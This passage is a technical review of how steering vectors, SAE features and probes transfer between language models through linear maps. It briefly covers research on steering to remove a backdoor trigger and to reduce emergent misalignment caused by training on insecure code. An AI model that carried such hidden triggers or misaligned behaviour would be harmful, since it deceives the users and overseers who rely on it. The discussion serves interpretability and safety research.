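They classified features as structural or semantic by rewriting sentences. A language model turned "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into sentences like "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish", which keep the grammar but change the meaning. A feature that responds to the last comma in a list is active in both, so it counts as structural. One that responds to food is active only in the first, so it counts as semantic. The method is imperfect, since a feature for the word "but" also counts as structural if the rewriting leaves that word in place.

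In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings and keep a similar core for grammar. They also point out a simpler reason, which is that structural features are active more often and so account for more of the variance. A map fitted by squared error will therefore preserve them first.

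A few features had known functions in GPT-2 small. Two "entropy features" write mostly to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and they still did so after the transfer to GPT-2 medium. Another feature reduces the attention that one of the later attention heads pays to the first token. After the transfer, it reduced this attention in one head and increased it in another. A feature's role depends on the layers that read it, and the map does not transfer those layers.

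### Reading one model's final vectors through another's output layer

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted an affine map between two models' last-layer vectors, which are the vectors the identifiability theorem covers. They then used the receiver's unembedding matrix to choose the next token from the mapped vectors. The theorem requires equal predictions and sufficiently varied vectors, although they describe it as requiring matching architectures, objectives and data. Their models don't make equal predictions.

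On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 70 and Llama-3-8B alone scored 58. Qwen's vectors scored 68 when read through Llama's output layer, and Llama's vectors scored 48 when read through Qwen's. In a second experiment, these scores were 70 and 58, the same as each model scored alone. A tiny Gemma model scored 22 alone, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing, and did no better when its vectors were read through a larger model's output layer.

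It makes sense that the score follows the sender, because a stitch at this point acts as a new output layer for the sender, as it did in the image classifiers. A stitch trained on correct answers could achieve this between unrelated models, but Gorbett and Jana fitted theirs to the receiver's vectors. Their second experiment used more than a million pairs of tokens, too many for the map to simply memorise. The result suggests that one model's final vectors predict the other's well enough to preserve many of the choices between tokens.

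Free text was harder for stitched models. Automatic judges gave the 11 best pairs between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 10, while large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the score correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two models divided text into the same tokens. This fits the theorem's requirement that both models have the same outputs, but token overlap doesn't fully explain the scores. Mistral-Nemo's vectors read through Qwen2.5-14B's output layer scored 4.1, and the reverse scored 1.9, although token overlap is the same in both directions.

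Gorbett and Jana also tried earlier layers and concluded that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two. When they mapped vectors from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through Qwen to the corresponding layer of Llama, the stitched network answered no questions correctly. But they sent the mapped vectors straight to the output layer, skipping the rest of Llama's layers. Llama's own middle-layer vectors might have failed this test too, and they do not report that control. Chen and colleagues ran the remaining layers and found working maps in the middle of the network, although only within model families.

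The paper also states that the middle-layer maps fitted their training pairs to machine precision. A map with about 4,000 inputs cannot normally fit over a million pairs exactly, and the paper's appendix reports a substantial training error for another pair of models. The tiny error probably means only that the computer solved the regression equations accurately, which it can do even when the best map fits badly.

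In another test, Gorbett and Jana varied the data used to fit the map. They trained a classifier of question types on one embedding model's vectors, then applied it to mapped vectors from another. With Qwen as the sender and a Mistral-based model as the receiver, accuracy was 96.6% when they fitted the map on the same dataset and 65.6% when they fitted it on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Guessing would give about 17%. The models must therefore share some linear structure that can be found using unrelated text, but much of the 96.6% accuracy depended on fitting the map to data from the task.

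### When control directions work as well

Studies of steering across model families disagree about how specific the transferred directions are. In an early success described by Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used affine maps and nonlinear autoencoders to transfer steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some vectors control refusal, and others remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. But Oozeer and colleagues fitted each map on the task's own data, so the maps may have reproduced the receiving model's own vectors. The nonlinear maps have even more freedom to do this.

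Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested a harder case with more controls. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how many of 115 answers contained unwanted code. The count rose from 4 to between 43 and 76. The steering vector was the average final-layer activation after this training minus the average before it. Subtracting a model's own vector lowered the count by between 21 and 51.

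Syed then mapped the vectors between all 12 ordered pairs of models. Six of the mapped vectors removed between 13 and 46 such answers, and the other six had almost no effect. He tested each of the six that worked against three controls of the same length: a random direction, a direction perpendicular to the mapped one, and a mapped direction from the wrong layer or model. A mapped vector failed a test if the control had at least half its effect. This happened in all six cases with random directions, and in five with each of the other two controls. Syed concludes that the mapped vectors affect behaviour without being specific to misalignment. Native vectors, used in their own models, clearly beat the controls in three of the four models.

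The lengths of the vectors may explain part of this contrast. In Llama, random vectors as long as its own steering vector had almost no effect, but random vectors as long as the one mapped from Qwen reduced the number of answers containing code by at least 23. Both tests used the same layer and prompts, and random vectors don't target any particular behavior, so the longer ones probably disrupted the model. The mapped vector may have pointed in the right direction but been so long that its direction no longer mattered. Rescaling it to the length of Llama's own vector would test this.

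The maps may also be unreliable, because Syed used the same 115 prompts to compute the vectors, fit the maps and test the steering. The smallest representation in this kind of model has more than 1,000 dimensions, so a linear map could fit almost any targets for 115 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that these mapped vectors were not specific, but it is weak evidence that the models have no corresponding direction. Controls are especially important for this behaviour, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from adding code to its answers.

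Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) found that transfer works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues' own results do not show this limit. In their two smallest receiving models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, transferred refusal vectors worked about as well as native ones when the data used to fit the map included harmful and harmless prompts. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, notes that Agarwal measures success by a win rate at a chosen steering strength. A high win rate is hard to interpret without the win rates of native and control directions.

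A comparison at a single steering strength can mislead even when the direction works. Pinto compared steering in the same model used as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent was 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in the chatbot, depending on the strength. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, steering was weaker in the agent at some strengths and stronger at others. The same problem could affect comparisons between models, so a study of transfer should report the steering effect across the full range of strengths for the mapped, native and control directions.

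### Choosing a harder control

Steering vectors easily outperform random vectors, so *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two controls that resemble a real steering vector more closely. One is a random direction within the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The other is computed from the same pairs of contrasting prompts as the steering vector, but with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random before averaging. This keeps the method and the kind of text the same, and is meant to remove only the consistent link to the concept.

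Reversing the signs does not always produce an unrelated direction, as *SteerCheck* also warns. The average of two differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0). Reversing the second gives an average of (0, 1), but reversing both gives (−3, 0), which is the original direction reversed. If all the differences are nearly alike, every choice of signs gives a vector close to the original line, so the control is least reliable for the concepts with the most consistent differences.

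Another useful control in transfer experiments is to map a random direction from the sender in the same way, which tests whether any output of the map would work. Armstrong and colleagues found that such directions had essentially none of the effect of the receivers' own refusal vectors. Together with their results for ordinary random directions, this makes it unlikely that their transfers succeeded just by disturbing the receivers in some generic way.

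They also tested whether the concept could be found in the receiver without a transfer. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to build a direction in the receiver with 97% of the effect of its standard refusal vector, so the transfer saved no labelling. For judging whether film reviews were positive, the transferred probe was about as accurate as the receiver's own probe trained on labels, while the main direction of variation among the receiver's unlabelled vectors was 22 percentage points less accurate than that probe. In that case, the transfer supplied information about the concept that this simple method could not find in the receiver.

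### What a successful transfer implies

If two models meet the conditions of the equal-width theorem, every last-layer direction in one has an exact counterpart in the other, even a random vector with no recognisable effect. A successful transfer between their last layers is therefore not further evidence that the direction represents a concept, because it follows from the models' equal predictions.

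For example, two SAEs trained on the sender with different random seeds can learn largely different features. An exact invertible map would transfer both with every feature activation unchanged, so the transfer could not show which set of features, if either, is correct.

No theorem guarantees that a direction in the middle layers of one ordinary language model has a counterpart in another, so successfully transferring a steering vector there is an empirical finding. It shows that a change along a direction in the sender has a similar effect to a change along the mapped direction in the receiver, for the kinds of text tested. This result is substantial when the map was fitted on unrelated text and the controls don't produce the effect. It does not show that the receiver normally uses the mapped vector, since many vectors can change a behaviour by a similar amount.

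It also doesn't show what the original direction represents. Suppose the harmful prompts used to compute a refusal vector are shorter than the harmless ones. The vector might then be (2, 1), with 2 units of "harmful request" and 1 unit of "short prompt". A good linear map carries both parts into the receiver, which refuses because of the first. The receiver's own vector, computed from the same prompts, would contain the same mixture, so even a cosine of 1 between it and the transferred vector would not reveal the error. Finding the error would require recomputing the vector from harmful and harmless prompts of equal length, which can be done in either model without transfer.

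## Why transfer depends on the data behind the map

A linear map between two models can fit one kind of text and fail badly on another. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) used ridge regression to fit a map from each of five larger language models to each of four smaller ones. They fitted each map on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, or GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They used vectors from three-quarters of the way through both models.

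| Map fitted on | Average R² on new questions from the same collection | Average R² on the other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | −1.73 |

In all 20 pairings, the map did worse on the other collection than always predicting the average. Armstrong and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of layers for one pairing, and the map failed in all of them. They concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning each have their own geometry, and that a map from the wrong domain actively interferes.

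A very negative R² is weaker evidence of interference than it seems, and whether directions transfer has to be tested separately. R² compares the map's error with the spread of the receiver's vectors around their average for that collection. Suppose a map predicted every difference between maths problems perfectly but shifted all its predictions by the same vector, 2.2 times as long as the typical distance from the average. R² would then be 1 − 2.2², or about −3.8. A steering vector is a difference between averages, so the shift would cancel and the steering vector would transfer perfectly.

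### One map for nine kinds of text

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, published eight months later, Armstrong and colleagues attribute these failures to the data used to fit the maps. They studied 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They used nine collections of prompts, including maths, law and programming.

Halfway through the models' layers, maps fitted on 600 prompts from one collection had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that collection and −1.94 on the other eight. The worst score was −3.82, for a map fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K, almost exactly the earlier result. But a single map fitted on all nine collections scored 0.47, nearly as high as the separate maps scored on their own collections. Fitting on eight collections and testing on the ninth gave −0.62, so a broad mixture of text did not make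 up for the lack of data from the test domain.

The single map shows that the domains rarely conflict, in the sense of needing the same direction to go to two different places, but they may still vary along different directions. If maths problems vary along one axis and film reviews along another, fitting on maths determines one row of the matrix and leaves the other unknown. Fitting on both determines both rows, so one matrix serves both domains even though they share no direction.

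The original failure is less surprising when we compare the number of questions with the number of dimensions. Once we subtract the average, the vectors for 200 questions can vary in at most 199 directions, while the larger models' vectors have thousands of coordinates, so the fit contains no information about the remaining directions.

### Three tools and three maps

Armstrong and colleagues then tested three tools.

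- The refusal direction is a steering vector, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, that should make a model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction is the average difference between a question's vector when followed by the right answer and when followed by wrong ones. The answer whose vector lies furthest along this direction counts as the model's choice. They computed one direction for TruthfulQA and another for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.
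- The sentiment probe is a linear classifier for whether a film review is positive.

They scored the first two by recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that the transferred tool achieves. For correctness, the baseline is to choose the answer whose words have the highest average log probability under the model. If the baseline gets 50% of the questions right, the receiver's own direction 70%, and the transferred direction 65%, recovery is 75%. Negative recovery means the transferred direction does worse than the baseline. For sentiment, the score is the difference in accuracy between the transferred probe and the receiver's own.

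The general map used 5,400 prompts from the nine collections. The task-specific map added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on: 512 harmful and harmless instructions, all the candidate answers to 400 questions, or 256 film reviews. None of these prompts had been used to define or test a tool. The arithmetic-only map used 600 questions from GSM8K. As a control, Armstrong and colleagues applied the general map to random directions.

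| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic only | 2% | −65% | 15% | −32.0 |
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |
| General, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| Control: random direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | −42.0 |

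For example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming while a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B was added. With the general map, it listed three jobs. When the data used to fit the map included task prompts, it answered "I can't help with that information", the same answer it gave with its own refusal direction.

Transfer often needed only a few extra prompts. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions raised the average recovery for refusal from 54% to 102%, although the worst of 500 such transfers recovered only 44%. Correctness on ARC needed more data. Its recovery was 43% after adding ten questions per dataset and 77% after adding 50.

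The averages for the general map are uncertain because they depend on which models are included. Their 95% intervals are 37 to 70% for refusal and −23 to 46% for ARC. The study excluded receivers whose own tools were too weak to give a meaningful ratio, which left ten receivers for refusal and nine for ARC. The refusal scores in the table come from one steering strength per receiver, but the pattern also holds over the full range of strengths, where the three maps recovered 5%, 67% and 95% of the native effect.

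### How coverage measures what the map has seen

Ridge regression shrinks a direction more when the fitting data vary less along it. Coverage measures how much of a tool remains after this shrinking. As before, let the rows of S and R be the sender's and receiver's vectors for the fitting prompts, one row per prompt, with the averages subtracted. Let the row vector v be the tool in the sender and vM the transferred tool.

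1. *Assume a linear correspondence.* For both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the tool, suppose that the receiver's vector is the sender's vector times a fixed matrix A, plus a constant and some noise. The noise has an average of zero and is independent of the sender's vector. On average, the receiver's own tool is then vA.
2. *Apply ridge regression.* The fitted map is M = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀR. Replacing R with SA plus noise gives, on average, M = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀS A.
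3. *Take one axis at a time.* Choose perpendicular axes along which the fitting data are uncorrelated, and let s be the sum of the squared coordinates along one of them. Before A acts, the map multiplies the tool's component along that axis by s / (s + λ). This factor is close to 1 if the data vary a lot along the axis, and it is 0 if they don't vary at all.
4. *Compare lengths.* Coverage, c, is the length of the shrunken tool divided by its original length.

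For example, let the data strengths s be 100 and 1 along two axes, and let the penalty λ be 10. The factors are 100/110, or 0.91, and 1/11, or 0.09. Multiplying the tool (0.6, 0.8) by these factors gives (0.545, 0.073), which has length 0.55. The original length was 1, so the coverage is 0.55. The map has almost removed the tool's larger component, which lay along the axis with little data.

Proposition 1 of Armstrong and colleagues states what this does to the transferred tool. On average, it differs from the receiver's own tool by

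−λ v(SᵀS + λI)⁻¹A,

and the angle θ between the two averages satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ ‖v‖ / ‖vA‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector of length 1. The factor κ is 1 if A stretches the tool as much as any other direction, and larger if it stretches the tool less.

Subtracting vA from the average of vM gives the first formula. For the second, suppose the map keeps a share k of the tool's component along some axis and loses 1 − k. Since k² + (1 − k)² is at most 1, the lost part of the whole tool has length at most ‖v‖ √(1 − c²). A can stretch this by at most a factor of ‖A‖, and dividing by the length of the native tool gives the bound.

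Increasing the strength along the second axis in the example shows the effect of extra data. For simplicity, let A leave every vector unchanged, so κ is 1 and the native tool is (0.6, 0.8).

| Data strength along the second axis | Transferred tool | Coverage | Angle to the native tool | Largest angle the bound allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.545, 0.073) | 0.55 | 46° | 57° |
| 10 | (0.545, 0.400) | 0.68 | 17° | 47° |
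| 100 | (0.545, 0.727) | 0.91 | 0° | 25° |

In the last row, the transferred tool is shorter than the native one but points in exactly the same direction. The bound can be quite pessimistic because it doesn't account for this uniform shrinking.

The bound is also often uninformative for the real tools. With task prompts, refusal had an average coverage of 0.995, which limits the angle to about 6 degrees if κ is 1. For ARC, the average was 0.83, which allows angles up to 34 degrees if κ is 1 and any angle if κ is above 1.8. The proposition therefore does not guarantee the 88% recovery on ARC.

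Coverage was still a good guide. Across more than 16,000 runs, its rank correlation with the tools' success was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness directions, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. However, tools with similar coverage can differ widely in recovery. TruthfulQA recovered 77% at an average coverage of 0.64, while ARC recovered 43% at 0.65.

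### Why coverage cannot show that two models correspond

The formula for coverage contains the sender's data, the tool and λ, but not the receiver's vectors. In the experiments, the receiver affected coverage only indirectly, because Armstrong and colleagues chose λ by the map's prediction error. High coverage means that the map had enough data to learn a linear correspondence along the tool, if there is one. Consistent with this, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do best with the general map, and its correlation with recovery across the refusal pairs was −0.05.

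The linear correspondence therefore needs separate evidence. Armstrong and colleagues found that a flexible nonlinear map raised R² by only 0.05 halfway through the models. They also fitted a separate linear map for each test prompt, using the prompts most similar to it. These local maps predicted worse than one global map when fitted on up to 400 prompts, and about equally well with 800 to 1,600. A linear map captures most of what they could predict, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained. The proposition treats the rest as noise, but some of it may be information present only in the receiver, or a relation too complicated to learn from 5,400 prompts.

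A more direct check, which needs no labels, is to replace the receiver's vector with the map's prediction and measure how much the receiver's next-token probabilities change. When Armstrong and colleagues chose the sender with the smallest change for each receiver, the general map's recovery for refusal rose from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best sender in hindsight would have raised it to 80%.

Coverage is closely related to the diversity condition in the theorem about equal predictions, which requires the embeddings to span the whole space. Spanning is a yes-or-no property of all the texts a model could receive, while coverage is a matter of degree and depends on the direction and the set of fitting prompts. Two models could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still yield a useless map if someone fitted it only on arithmetic. At the last layer, models with the same tokens and equal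 predictions don't need a map fitted on prompts, because the unembeddings determine A without any texts.

The theorem also guarantees the linear relation that Proposition 1 assumes, but only at the last layer. In these experiments, however, R² for the map fitted on all nine collections fell from 0.62 a quarter of the way through the models to 0.34 at the end, so the last layers were not the easiest to match. This is another reason to doubt Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that only the last one or two layers are linearly compatible.

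### Building the tool in the receiver instead

To see what the sender contributes, Armstrong and colleagues also built each tool in the receiver from the prompts they had added to the map. They used the direction in which the vectors vary most when they had no labels, and computed the tool in the usual way when they did.

| Tool and prompts | Transferred | Built without labels | Built with labels |
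| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, 256 per kind | 102% | 97% | 100% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

For refusal, the sender adds almost nothing, but Armstrong and colleagues still take the transfer as evidence that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models.

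That inference seems too strong for the maps fitted with task prompts, because they can reproduce the receiver's own refusal direction even if the sender never refuses anything. The sender only needs to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Mistral-7B comes close to this case. It refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so it was used only as a sender. When the map was fitted with all the task prompts, every transfer recovered at least 67%, including those from Mistral-7B. The 54% recovery with the general map is cleaner evidence of a correspondence, because that map was not fitted on the harmful and harmless instructions.

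Transfer is more informative for sentiment and for correctness on ARC, where the direction of greatest variance in the receiver does not reveal the concept. With ten reviews, the transferred probe was 9 points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews in the receiver. On ARC, the transferred direction performed as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions.

It is less clear what the correctness direction represents. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, at first suggested that models internally hold more information about the right answer than their output uses. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction chose the right answer to 66.5% of the ARC questions, compared with 44.4% for the answers' log probabilities. According to the paper's revised version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, the direction mostly reads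 out the model's own decision on knowledge tests and is less accurate than asking the model for the letter of the answer. TruthfulQA is an exception. The gain on ARC therefore partly reflects a weak baseline, and a successful transfer may show only that both models' decisions are readable in similar ways.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can read a decision from a model's vectors without finding anything that caused it. In tests of 16 language models on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, the models' vectors contained shared information about whether they would answer correctly, and linear probes for this information transferred between models with 66% accuracy. But removing the corresponding directions from a model changed only 1.5% of its answers in a small test and 5.5% in a larger one.

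This may be because the probes detected how hard a problem was. A model can represent difficulty without using it to choose an answer, and models trained on similar text could easily represent it similarly. The small effect does not prove that the information was unused, since removing a linear subspace may leave a nonlinear copy in place. But it does mean that a probe's transfer is not evidence about how either model arrives at its answers.

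Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found both errors in the same networks. Probes could read the count from certain vectors in the last layer, but replacing these vectors did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that a probe weights most heavily with those to which the model's output is most sensitive. Interventions suggested that many of the probe's features reflected a behaviour but did not drive it.

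Steering is a better test than probing because it changes the receiver's behaviour, but a map that fits well may not steer well. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a map's R² and how often inserting the mapped vectors corrected the receiver's wrong answers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested a nonlinear map between three pairs of models. In each pair, the mapped vector was closest to the receiver's own vector for the same question 45 to 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. Inserting the mapped vectors shifted the receiver's answers towards the right question in only one pair, where it did so in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none for the wrong question's vector. Mistral-7B was the receiver in both failures, which are hard to interpret without knowing whether its own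 vectors would pass the same test.

### From shared directions to shared computation

Even a perfect linear map between two models' vectors does not show that the models compute their answers the same way. Suppose two networks add three numbers. At some layer, the first holds (a, b, c, a + b) and then adds the last two entries. The second holds (a, b, c, b + c) and adds the first and last. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the vectors are (2, 3, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 4, 7), and both networks answer 9.

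A matrix converts either set of vectors into the other without error. A probe for a + b also works in both networks, since it can read a and b separately from the second and add them. But the second network never uses a + b as an intermediate step.

Steering may not reveal the difference. Adding 1 to the first network's fourth entry raises its answer by 1. If the three inputs vary freely, the least-squares map with the smallest entries turns this change into (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), which raises the second network's answer by 2/3. A researcher would report 67% recovery for a step that the second network does not perform.

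Researchers compare computations by looking for circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a task. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* tested neither circuits nor SAE features, and Armstrong and colleagues note that these may need a different kind of map. (Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs, but only between models of the same family.) A map between two residual streams does not show which attention head in the receiver performs the same function as a given head in the sender, or whether any single head does.

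The existing evidence compares circuits that researchers found separately in each model. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The overlap between GPT-2 and Llama was 0.68 for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), 0.49 for factual questions and 0.38 for a test of resolving pronouns. This would fit the idea that arithmetic allows fewer methods. However, the study matched connections by pairing features whose activations were correlated, and correlated features can play different roles, as the readouts above do.

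Such figures need a baseline from within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in one model using different versions of the same task. The circuits' most important connections overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.66 on average. The two studies match connections differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, this result suggests that low overlap between models could come from the choice of prompts or the search method, not only from differences between the models.

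*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives less reason to expect specific circuits to transfer between models. It found different circuits for the same kinds of task in models with about a billion parameters. If this also holds for much larger models, researchers would have to search for circuits again in each new model. The study suggests looking for regularities shared by a class of models, such as circuits that build on attention to the previous token.

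A direct test would use a circuit from one model to predict which parts of another matter for the task. Researchers would then disable those parts and check whether performance drops more than when they disable equally active parts chosen at random. They would also need to change the intermediate values, since two circuits can reach the same answers through different steps, such as adding three numbers in different orders.
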